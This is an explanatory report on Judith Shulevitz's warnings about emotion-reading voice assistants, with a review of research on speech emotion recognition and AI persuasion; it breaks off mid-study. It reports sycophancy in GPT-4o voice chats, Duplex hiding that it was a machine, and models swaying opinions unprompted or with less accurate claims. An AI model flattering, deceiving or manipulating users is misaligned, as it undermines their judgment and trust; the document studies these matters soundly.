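# Judith Shulevitz on emotion detection in voice and the risk of machine persuasion

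## What did Judith Shulevitz report and warn about?

Judith Shulevitz is an American journalist and culture critic who has written and edited for *Slate*, *The New Republic* and *The Atlantic*. In *The Atlantic*'s November 2018 cover story, she reported on voice assistants and on software that detects emotion in speech. She warned that assistants that can detect and imitate emotion would gain power over the people who talk to them.

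A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant, is software that people operate by talking to it, often through an internet-connected "smart speaker" at home. Prosody is how something is said (pitch, loudness, rhythm, tone) rather than the words themselves. Affective computing is the field that builds machines to detect, interpret or imitate human emotion. Rosalind Picard, an engineering professor at MIT, named the field, and Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, says she defined it in 1995 as computing that "relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". Influencing people's feelings, as well as measuring them, was therefore one of the field's stated aims from early on.

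Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness or bypasses a person's judgment instead of giving reasons. For example, a seller who explains what a car can do is persuading the customer, while one who notices that the customer is lonely and pretends to be a friend to close the deal is manipulating them. Shulevitz does not sort her worries into these two categories, but when she writes about power she mostly has manipulation in mind.

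### The Siri essay of 2014

Shulevitz began *Siri, You're Messing Up a Generation of Children* (*The New Republic*, 2014) with her ten-year-old daughter, whom she overheard asking an iPhone about the meaning of life, then abusing Siri and telling it that it was fired. The rudeness did not trouble her much. When an advice columnist at *The New York Times* told another mother to stop her son from insulting Siri, Shulevitz thought the advice was clueless, since children yell at toys all the time. She was puzzled that such a limited program had any emotional pull at all.

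She attributed this to the voice. A child knows its mother's voice before birth, and a listener who can't see a speaker's body is free to imagine one. She also cited evolutionary theorists' point that for the 200,000 years or so in which humans have chatted, only other humans talked back, so people never needed a quick way to tell human speech from nearly human speech. Telling them apart still takes mental effort, so people respond to manufactured speech as if it were human, "if only for a moment or two". Because this explains only a brief confusion, she turned to Peter Kahn, a developmental psychologist at the University of Washington who studies children and robots, to explain how it could lead to friendship.

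For *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues brought 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 into a laboratory, one at a time, to spend fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot named Robovie. The robot greeted the child, talked about an aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. An experimenter interrupted the game during Robovie's turn and ordered the robot into a closet. Robovie objected, saying that this was unfair, its feelings were hurt and it was scared of the dark. The researchers then interviewed each child for fifty minutes.

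Most of the children said that Robovie was intelligent (79%) and had feelings (60%). Most also thought they might like its company if they were lonely (84%) and would have trusted it with a secret (57%). When asked whether it was alive, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. Shulevitz quotes one child from this last group, who called it "half living, half not". Just over half (54%) thought it wrong to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. But only 14% objected to someone owning the robot, and 11% to selling it.

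Shulevitz leaves out the important detail that a hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout. The children were responding to a person's timing and judgment delivered through a machine, and 81% of them rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was in charge. Robovie also had arms and eyes and could offer a hug. Kahn and colleagues ran no version with a voice alone, so the experiment cannot show that speech was responsible for the children's responses. The findings are more relevant to a future assistant that converses as well as a person than to the Siri of 2014. The effect was also weaker among the 15-year-olds, 43% of whom credited the robot with feelings, compared with 67% of the 9-year-olds and 70% of the 12-year-olds.

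Kahn worried about manners and morals. A robot that does whatever a child demands might teach the child to be a master, and he told Shulevitz that the children had seen Robovie as "slave-like". Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist whom Shulevitz also interviewed, feared that people would come to accept a performance of connection in place of real connection.

Shulevitz was also concerned about who is listening, and wrote that "friends don't collect data on friends." Apple sent every question a child asked Siri to its servers and kept it for two years. It removed the identifying number after six months, but Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California told Shulevitz that others could still trace the recordings to a particular phone.

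### The *Atlantic* story, link by link

Four years later, people had the devices in their kitchens. An Amazon spokeswoman told Shulevitz that the company had sold "tens of millions" of its Echo speakers. The research firm Canalys counted more than 40 million smart speakers worldwide at the end of 2017 and expected 100 million by the end of 2018. Amazon and Google had discounted their speakers so steeply over the holidays that industry observers suspected the companies lost money on each one.

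*Alexa, Should We Trust You?* (*The Atlantic*, November 2018) argues that a voice encourages people to confess, and that software is learning to detect their mood and then to simulate feeling in return. This creates a bond, which brings power over them. Shulevitz makes these points between digressions on Pixar films and frogs, and never states the whole argument this directly.

Shulevitz reported that she had more than once told her Google Assistant, which she had set to a chipper young male voice, that she was lonely. She would not usually have admitted this to anyone but her therapist. The software gave a scripted reply about wishing it had arms to hug her, then offered a joke or some music, and she found this somewhat comforting. Manufacturers had also been picking up expressions of depression and threats of suicide from other users, and Amazon had written a reply for Alexa that gave a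 support organization's phone number. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Southern California, told her that people reveal more to a machine because they worry less about the impression they make.

Diana Van Lancker Sidtis, a speech scholar at New York University, traced the history of the voice back to frogs in the primeval swamp, whose croaks signaled who and where they were. Human voices carry the same kind of information (size, sex, stress) in their prosody, which listeners mostly take in without noticing. Shulevitz knows that her Assistant is software, but she adds that "evolution has not prepared me to know."

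Amazon and Google were working to produce the same effect, and both had "personality teams". Toni Reid, the Amazon vice president in charge of the Alexa Experience, wanted Alexa to seem smart, humble and sometimes funny, while her colleague Al Lindsay took the ship's computer in *Star Trek* as his model. At Google, Gummi Hafsteinsson described the Assistant in terms much like Reid's. James Giangola, who designed the Assistant's conversation, gave the actress who voiced it a backstory that included a childhood in Colorado, a win on a children's quiz show and a taste for kayaking. He also showed Shulevitz how small the adjustments can be. When a man asks for a flight on June 31, the reply "There are only 30 days in June" sounds stiff. "Actually, June has only 30 days" puts the new information last, where speakers usually put it, and "actually" softens the correction.

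Rohit Prasad, head scientist on Alexa's artificial-intelligence team, called Alexa an "action engine". A search engine returns a list of results, but Alexa gives one answer, so the user never sees the alternatives. Shulevitz discusses his remark in terms of trust, but it bears directly on persuasion.

Google hired Emma Coats from Pixar to shape the Assistant's character. She told Shulevitz that the Assistant should speak like a person but never pretend to be one. Google seemed to break this rule in May 2018, when it played recordings of its Duplex system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex spoke with ums and pauses, and neither receptionist realized she was talking to a machine. Google promised afterwards that Duplex would always identify itself. Shulevitz responded that others were building equally deceptive voices and might be less honorable.

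None of this required a machine to recognize emotion, which Shulevitz says the smart speakers of 2018 could not do, so she spoke to researchers about that ability. Picard told her that most artificial intelligence dealt with the nouns and verbs of behavior, whereas researchers in her laboratory wanted "the adverbs," such as whether someone snatches up a phone or lifts it happily. Affectiva, the company Picard had co-founded in 2009, hoped to put cameras and microphones in cars to judge whether a driver was distracted or upset. Taniya Mishra led its work on voice, training computers on recordings that people had labeled by emotion. Elizabeth Shriberg, chief science officer of the start-up Ellipsis Health, described software that would analyze a patient's speech during an annual checkup and prompt the doctor to ask about the patient's mood before the appointment ended. Shulevitz had hoped that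 computers would at least be unable to detect irony, but Björn Schuller, a professor at Imperial College London and the University of Augsburg, told her that he had already taught machines to spot sarcasm.

Shulevitz calls the next step emotion production, in which a machine generates speech that sounds as if it had feelings. She reasons that once computers can break speech down into its emotional components, they will sooner or later be able to recombine them into a credible performance of, say, empathy. This is a forecast, and she quotes nobody who had built such a machine. As a possible use, Mishra described to her a car she could rant to after work. It would point out in a reassuring voice that she always felt like this on a certain day of the week, or play a song that had cheered her up before. Shulevitz thought such a device would be a companion rather than an assistant, and that the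 bond could serve "for good or for ill".

She means the "good" seriously. She listens to more music now that she can ask for it. Her stepson and daughter-in-law bought an Echo so that their two-year-old could hear songs without a screen, and in a survey by National Public Radio and Edison Research, close to half of recent buyers with children said they wanted to cut screen time. A mother in Washington could settle an argument at dinner without reaching for her phone. The speakers leave people's hands free, and people can confide a shameful feeling to a machine without feeling ashamed.

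### What the bond could do

Shulevitz names several kinds of danger in *The Atlantic*, and selling is not the most prominent. She begins with surveillance, arguing that companies, hackers and authoritarian governments already misuse what they know about people, and that homes that register their owners' emotional states would give them more to misuse. By the end of her research, she was keeping her iPhone's microphone off and unplugging her speakers when she did not plan to use them for a while.

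Shulevitz also warned about "frictionlessness", a word she kept hearing from the designers. To Reid it meant the convenience of not having to walk to the computer or enter a passcode. Shulevitz pictured a prison full of consumers held captive by their own whims, and she cited the urbanist Adam Greenfield, who argues that the aim is to remove the moment of thought between noticing a desire and satisfying it in the market. Greenfield made the same case in *Rise of the machines*, an article reposted by Electronics Media, using the example of Amazon's Dash Button, a small gadget for reordering a household product with one press. Reid had come to Alexa from the Dash Wand, a scanner for adding groceries to an Amazon cart. The objection does not depend on emotion, since it would apply equally to a cold assistant that fulfilled wishes instantly.

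Shulevitz also feared that assistants would affect people's character. She warned that assistants always on hand would crowd out the silence in which people think. They might flatter users "in our ugliest moments" or change the subject when a feeling became too intense, because they would be programmed to keep the mood light, whereas a real confidant would offer tough love. She worried most about children, who might take on a "mass-produced interiority" and lose some ability to name their own feelings if they grew up among voices that give canned responses to standard emotions.

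In her *Atlantic* article, Shulevitz writes that the assistants themselves "could come to wield quite a lot of power over us". She was blunter about who is behind them in her radio and television interviews. In *Alexa, I'm lonely*, on the history podcast BackStory, she asked whether it wouldn't be dangerous to grow attached to something that was "actually there to sell you stuff", or to something that was tied to the government and had the power of persuasion. The article only hints at these fears, in a reminder that radio served Hitler as well as Franklin Roosevelt and a late joke about loyal friends who sell people's secrets. She also told BackStory that the downside outweighed the upside, a firmer verdict than the article gives. In CBS News' *How will digital assistants like Alexa or Siri change us?*, she linked emotion-reading directly to influence, saying that software that understands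 a person's mood could create a lot of intimacy, "and with that intimacy comes real power".

In Hmm Daily's *The Worst Thing We Read Yesterday* (2018), the reviewer called Shulevitz's reporting wide-ranging and thorough, but found rueful confession a feeble answer to an industry that, judging by Facebook, does not care whom it hurts. The reviewer concluded that the only worthwhile way to address a smart speaker is with a hammer. This complaint is more about remedies than facts, and it is fair, because the *Atlantic* story proposes no laws or design rules.

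Shulevitz fears both that machines will read feelings well and that they will read them crudely. She told BackStory that computers could already judge emotion as well as people can, "and in some cases better". She wrote in *The Atlantic* that the labeling behind such systems "can't capture the protean complexity of human sentiment". Both could be true, since a label like "sad" might be right often enough to time a sales pitch and still be far too blunt to describe grief. But greater accuracy would ease one fear and worsen the other, because the system would oversimplify feelings less and give its owner more information to use.

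Her own confession complicates things further. The Google Assistant that consoled her could not hear that she was lonely. It matched her words to a stored reply, and that was enough to comfort her a little. Some of the attachment she describes, then, needs no emotion detection whatever, and the question is how much more power the detection would add. On that point she relied heavily on people who were building the technology, Picard, Mishra and Shriberg among them, and she quoted no scientist who doubted that it worked. Affectiva was pleased enough with the result to recommend the story on its website, in a notice also titled *Alexa, Should We Trust You?*

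## Can software tell how people feel from their voices?

Shulevitz told BackStory that computers already judged emotion as well as people do, and sometimes better. Her claim covered faces and gestures as well as voices. Speech emotion recognition software assigns an emotion label or score to a recording of speech. Researchers have tested it a good deal since 2018, and it does worse on everyday speech than she suggested.

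### How a machine learns to label a voice

Developers start with recordings. The voice team at Affectiva, which Shulevitz visited for her *Atlantic* story, took most of its speech from web videos and from a nonprofit consortium that collects natural speech for researchers. Workers in Cairo listened to the clips and marked the emotion each one conveyed, along with the grunts, giggles and pauses. Three to five of them had to agree on each label, and Taniya Mishra, who led the work, said that one hour of speech could take up to 20 hours to label. Once the computers had enough human-labeled examples of an emotion, they could start labeling new clips themselves. This produces more data, but the new labels are still based on the judgment of the workers in Cairo, including their mistakes, so it may not lead to the ever greater precision that Shulevitz describes.

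The software also needs the sound as numbers. Engineers used to choose the measurements, such as pitch, loudness and tempo, and one standard set has 88 of them. Newer systems learn their own numerical description from large amounts of speech. In Krakovsky's *Artificial (Emotional) Intelligence* (2018), Björn Schuller, the professor who told Shulevitz about sarcasm, called learning from the raw signal one of the major breakthroughs of the previous couple of years.

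During training, the program predicts a label for each clip, compares it with the listeners' label and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the difference. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent system. A speech model turns the clip into a long series of numbers, the system averages these over the length of the clip, and a small network converts the average into a probability for each emotion. A weary "I'm fine" might be scored as 50% neutral and 30% sad, with the remaining 20% spread across the other emotions.

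At least five people had labeled each clip that Feng and colleagues used, and no emotion won the vote for about 19% of the training clips. Developers often discard such clips. Feng and colleagues kept them and trained the system to reproduce the spread of votes, reasoning that speech often conveys several emotions at once.

### What the labels measure

The workers in Cairo had only the recordings, so they marked how each speaker sounded to them, and the software learns to predict those impressions. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) distinguishes three things that people often confuse: the emotion an actor was asked to perform, the emotion a listener hears and the emotion a speaker reports feeling. Even listeners who agree perfectly about how someone sounds can be wrong about how that person feels.

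The main scientific objection to reading feelings from voices is that the same way of speaking can have different causes. A loud, fast voice might belong to someone who is furious, delighted or trying to be heard on a bad phone line. A researcher speaking in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* rejects the "problematic premise that emotion can be neatly distilled into data".

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own feelings with outside listeners' ratings. They used 273 monologues, and the speakers had rated themselves straight after each one. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is none. The ratings showed no agreement on how calm or excited the speakers were (−0.04) and modest agreement on how negative or positive they felt (0.30).

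Software trained on listeners' ratings ran into the same gap. One audio model scored 0.48 at predicting how excited the speakers sounded to listeners, but only 0.03 at predicting how excited the speakers said they were. Shulevitz writes that voices give away feelings people try to hide, because people control the muscles of the voice less well than those of the face. In these monologues, neither the listeners nor the software picked up the speakers' own sense of their excitement. (People are not perfect judges of their own feelings either, so some of the mismatch may lie in the self-reports.)

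Predictions of how positive or negative speakers felt were better, reaching 0.6 to 0.8, when the speakers talked about things that seemed personally important to them. But the models that used the transcript did better than the one that used the audio, so the improvement came more from what people said than from how they said it.

### Scores on ordinary speech

Research papers often report accuracies above 90%, which may be where the idea of superhuman emotion detection comes from. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that many of these papers test the software on the same speakers it was trained on. The software may be recognizing a person's voice rather than an emotion, and it fails on new speakers.

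Accuracy can also mislead when one emotion dominates. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), one model's accuracy averaged 85.1% across emotions, yet all the models missed nearly every sad, fearful, angry or surprised remark. If few remarks are angry, a model can have high accuracy for anger by labelling nearly every remark "not angry".

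Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, an accuracy score that balances misses against false alarms for each emotion and then averages over all emotions. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) gives the standard recipe. Precision (P) is the share of a system's alarms that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real cases that it catches. For each emotion,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a test contains 400 angry clips, and a system correctly labels 200 of them as angry but also labels 300 other clips as angry. Its precision for anger is 200/500, or 0.40, its recall is 200/400, or 0.50, and its F1 is about 0.44. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so fear counts as much as neutral speech even if fear is much rarer.

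*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a large contest scored this way. The contest attracted 93 research teams, who had to sort podcast clips into anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. The test had 3,200 clips, 400 per category.

The baseline system scored 0.329. Feng and colleagues scored just above 0.4, which beat 95% of the submissions. The winning system, which Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) present in *MEDUSA*, combined 14 models and scored 0.432, labeling 43% of the clips correctly. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *ABHINAYA*, reached 0.440 after the deadline, once they had finished training one of their models.

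The best software in the field mislabeled more than half of the clips. Random guessing would get only one in eight right, though, so these systems do detect something real. They are also improving, since the best team in the previous year's contest scored only about 0.35. No one could get a perfect score, because listeners themselves disagree about so many clips.

Much of what the system picked up was in the words. On Dutta and colleagues' practice clips, a language model given only the transcripts, with no training for the task, scored 0.328. Their two trained speech-only models scored 0.344 and 0.377. The language model did better than both at detecting fear. The combined system was fairly good at detecting happiness (0.63) and poor at detecting fear (0.26) and contempt (0.23).

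### Hearing a tone and acting on it

An audio language model is a large language model that takes in sound directly, not just a transcript. Assistants built on one could in principle respond to a sigh. So far, these models are not especially good at naming emotions. In *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on 280 clips with seven possible emotions. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 44.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On podcast speech, *Audio System One Model* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.383 for a dedicated system and 0.311 for the best audio language model without special training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

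Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested how much such models use sound. Their benchmark, LISTEN, compares six models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and a Qwen3 model that reads only text. In some clips, actors say a bland sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" with strong feeling. From the sound alone, the five audio models named the right emotion in 17% to 35% of these clips, where guessing would score 12.5%. When Qwen2.5-Omni also received the transcript, its score dropped from 34% to 20%, presumably because the bland words drew it toward "neutral". The models did even worse on laughs and sighs without words. None of them beat the score from always giving the most common answer.

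For Shulevitz's warning, it matters more whether a tone of voice changes what an assistant does. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hear2Act*, tested this with 480 simulated errands, such as booking a flight. When the assistant suggests an option that does not quite suit, the customer says "That could work..." in a hesitant voice. A good assistant would ask what is wrong. Two small audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B, found the best option in 14.3% of cases from the transcript alone and in 15.1% with the sound added. When the researchers made the models first write down whether the customer seemed satisfied, and then use that note, success rose to 39.6%. The models could already detect the hesitation, but they made little use of it without this extra step.

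Larger models have a similar problem. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, played models one recording at a time and asked which of two replies suited the speaker's tone. GPT-4o was right 54% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 55%, barely better than chance. But Gemini 3 Pro reached 91% when it heard two versions of the same sentence side by side and was told to pay attention to emotion. Five people who tried a sample of the single-recording task scored between 62% and 100%.

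In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran the broadest of these tests, VoxParity, on 28 systems from 11 companies in September 2026. Each of its 183 scenarios keeps the caller's words the same but changes the sound, which changes what the system should do. For example, if a caller sobs while offering a debt collector forty dollars, the agent should start a hardship review instead of taking the payment. Mangla could also run 23 of the systems on transcripts alone, and 11 of these changed their actions in response to the sound more than the words could explain.

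The four leading systems, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recognized most of the cues about as often as human volunteers did. They usually acted on panic, gasping or grief. But when the cue was quieter, such as confusion, resignation or tears over a debt, they still followed the caller's literal request 52% of the time. They acted on emotion mainly where the scenario included a written rule about it. Mangla's rules mostly protect the caller, but a company that wanted to profit from sad customers could presumably write its own.

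Schuller also claims to have taught machines to spot sarcasm. He told Shulevitz that the software looks for a mismatch between words and tone, as when someone whose car will be in the shop for another week says a drawn-out "Su-per." She gives no error rate. On LISTEN's sarcastic clips, no model working from sound alone beat the 39.0% score from always guessing the most common emotion. With the transcript added, which is closer to Schuller's method, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 42.6%.

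This does not refute him, because the models had to name the feeling behind the sarcasm, which is harder than noticing the sarcasm. VoxParity suggests that systems can notice sarcasm, but that this is not much use yet. In one scenario, a shopper says "Oh absolutely, add that on" about a warranty and plainly means no. Thirteen systems recognized the sarcasm, but all of them began signing the shopper up anyway.

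### Real callers and false alarms

Most of the voices in Hear2Act and VoxParity were synthetic. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) used calls in which an automated agent phoned real patients for routine follow-up on their eye care. Most of the team works for Ufonia, a London company. Three people labeled 150 patient turns from six calls as frustrated or not, choosing the turns so that half were frustrated. One of the three then labeled 564 more turns from another 24 calls. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and Voxtral Mini 3B) judged every turn twice, once from the sound and once from the transcript.

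Across more than 2,000 of these calls, about 59% of patient turns were only one or two words long. The three human labelers were unanimous almost as often on one-word turns (75.0%) as on all turns (78.5%), though they could listen to the surrounding conversation and the models could not.

From the transcript, every model identified only 3 or 4 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, as expected, since a written "No" looks the same however the patient says it. From the sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 23, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's count fell to 4 when the instructions did not tell it to listen to the delivery.

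Other recent models do no better with mild feeling. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Muse Spark 1.3, on neutral sentences that a synthetic voice spoke with mild frustration. None flagged more than 3.1% of the clips. On excerpts from both calm and frustrated clips, human listeners were right 65.3% of the time, while the models did no better than chance. Seven of the eight models detected strong, acted anger in 73% to 100% of cases.

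Shulevitz's statement on BackStory is therefore roughly true of people who are shouting but false of people who are slightly fed up, and a voice assistant in a kitchen probably picks up more mild annoyance than shouting. Her article cites a 2017 study in *American Psychologist* which, by her account, argues that people recognize each other's feelings better when they talk without seeing each other. That supports her view that voices carry a lot of emotion. But the study compares people who can see each other with people who can't, which gives no reason to think that software can detect what people hear.

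Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when the feeling it looks for is uncommon. Suppose that one turn in ten is sad, and that the software correctly classifies 70% of the sad turns and 70% of the others. In 1,000 turns, it detects 70 of the 100 sad ones and wrongly flags 270 of the other 900. So 270 of its 340 alarms, or about four in five, are false. The result was very similar in the clinical calls, where Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 23 correct alarms and 77 false ones on one-word turns.

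How much this matters depends on who uses the software. In the example, about 21% of the flagged turns are sad, twice the share among all turns. That could be good enough for an advertiser, who loses very little by offering comfort to someone who is cheerful, but a nurse who followed up every alarm would spend most of the day phoning people who were fine.

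## Does a machine that sounds caring gain influence over people?

Shulevitz's warning about power combines three claims: that people will confide in a responsive machine and come to prefer it, that a talking machine can change what they think or do, and that emotional skill makes it more persuasive. There is now strong evidence that machines can persuade people, and some evidence that people grow more willing to confide in them. There is much less evidence that sounding caring, or knowing how someone feels, adds to a machine's influence.

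### Confiding in a machine

People still confide in machines because they expect less judgment, which is much the reason Jonathan Gratch gave Shulevitz. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people in three experiments to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the chatbot. On average, people expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental. Those who chose the chatbot expected it to be much less judgmental than a human, while those who chose a human expected no difference. The human partners were all strangers, so people might choose differently between a chatbot and a close friend.

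In two of the experiments, the researchers ignored these choices and randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with either an AI or a person, both instructed to be supportive and empathetic. People generally rated the AI above the human partners only if they had wanted an AI. Yet when a language model graded the transcripts, it rated the AI as equally empathetic toward everyone. Some of the feeling of being cared for seems to come from people's expectations.

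Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap came from people becoming more willing to choose a human stranger after talking to one. The share choosing the AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in the human group, while in the AI group it rose only from about 68% to 70.1%. Shi and colleagues, however, conclude that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again.

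Their fourth study gives better evidence of a shift toward machines. Working with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, they asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some people personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let a third group talk about anything. Each person was also assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose a human. They could say yes to both.

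| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI (before → after) | Would choose a human (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Daily use alone did not make people want to confide in ChatGPT, since the non-personal group hardly changed. But a little personal talk may be enough to have that effect. In the "anything" group, only about 10% of conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet preference for AI rose almost as much.

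People were also more likely to end up choosing an AI if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. This fits Shulevitz's idea that a caring response creates a bond, but it is only a correlation. People who shared more problems probably got more validation, and they may have been warming to the AI anyway.

The main results do not show whether the expressive voice contributed, because the researchers adjusted for voice type instead of comparing the voices. The study also measured whom people said they would turn to, not whom they actually turned to. At the end, about three-quarters of the participants said they would still choose a human. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained, and they were probably unusually willing to talk to a chatbot every day.

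### Changing minds by talking

Someone can enjoy confiding in a machine without being influenced by it. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a spoken conversation with a machine changes people's opinions. They asked 616 adults in the UK to rate feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). About a quarter of them then recorded their own views, as a comparison group. The others talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers told one version of the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, told another to maintain that it had gone too far, and gave a third no position. They did not tell any version to persuade people.

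All three versions changed opinions. Relative to the comparison group, the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points toward its view, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points toward its own. The version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". An assistant can apparently influence its users even if nobody has asked it to. But the researchers tested only one model on one topic, and measured opinions only right after the conversation.

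GPT-4o did this without hearing anyone's tone of voice. One program transcribed the speech, GPT-4o read the transcript, and another program read GPT-4o's reply aloud, with a fixed instruction to sound cheerful and positive. GPT-4o could react to what people said about their feelings but not to a sigh or a shaky voice. Everyone who talked to it heard the same cheerful voice, and no group had the conversation in text, so the experiment can't show whether the voice made the model more persuasive.

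The study by Frantzi and colleagues does provide some evidence about sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them to please them. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts, and it labeled 87% to 98% of the conversations in each group as sycophantic. People in these conversations felt more positive afterward and rated the conversation as more persuasive, but sycophancy was not associated with how much their opinions changed.

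This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, so the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with an effect of up to about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the model's effect when it had no assigned position. Flattery may also influence people by hardening opinions they already hold. Frantzi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Myra Cheng and colleagues that found this.

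The arguments seem to have mattered more. The model offered new facts or examples in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. When users disagreed with it, the "not far enough" version addressed their reasons 83% of the time, compared with only 24.5% for the "too far" version. Users rated all three versions about equally persuasive, even though one had changed opinions more than twice as much as the others. People may not be able to tell when a pleasant conversation has influenced them.

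### Facts, personal details and speed

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led much larger experiments on persuasion in text chats. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the chats.

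A model instructed to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also tried deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgment and draws out the other person's experiences. This is probably the closest of their strategies to a caring manner, and it moved opinions less than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

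Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and political party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no version of it added more than 1 point. None of this information was about mood, which might be more useful to a persuader than age because it can reveal when someone is vulnerable. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that any extra knowledge about a person makes a persuader much more effective.

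A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an assistant can mislead people without exploiting their feelings, by giving them many plausible but false reasons.

AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come largely from how much it can write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It still beat them by 4.1 points after 43 of them practiced against it and studied what it would have said in their place. But when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before each one, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

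A voice assistant can't talk that fast. The AI's normal messages averaged 294 words, which would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to a kitchen speaker for that long. A machine may therefore be less persuasive in speech than in text. But even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

### From opinions to actions

Shulevitz worried about machines that sell, which means getting people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI can do this, using two text experiments with 14,779 people. An AI tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty or facial recognition, under their own name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment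 and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. It also led people to give more money to the organization behind the petition.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

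One of the eight strategies relied on emotion, using vivid images and appeals to empathy and moral outrage. It worked, but so did the other seven, and all eight results fell within a range of 7.5 points. Emotional appeals seem to be one useful technique among several. This also means that the earlier findings about facts and about how little personal details add may not apply to shopping.

The increase in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. If selling works similarly, an assistant may be better at getting people to buy things they already half want than at creating new desires. That would be closer to removing the pause before a purchase, which Adam Greenfield complains about, than to mind control.

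Signing a petition is free, and neither experiment measured purchases, but machines can also persuade people to give or spend money. In the debating study's final experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. They also cite separate research in which AI persuaded people to make purchases.

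### What an emotional voice adds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested whether simulated feeling in a machine's voice, which Shulevitz calls emotion production, changes people's choices. They used synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin in five styles (authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain), each in a normal and an exaggerated version, plus a neutral voice for comparison. Thirty-six Chinese participants, with an average age of 22.6, used the voices on a mock shopping site and in a question-answering task.

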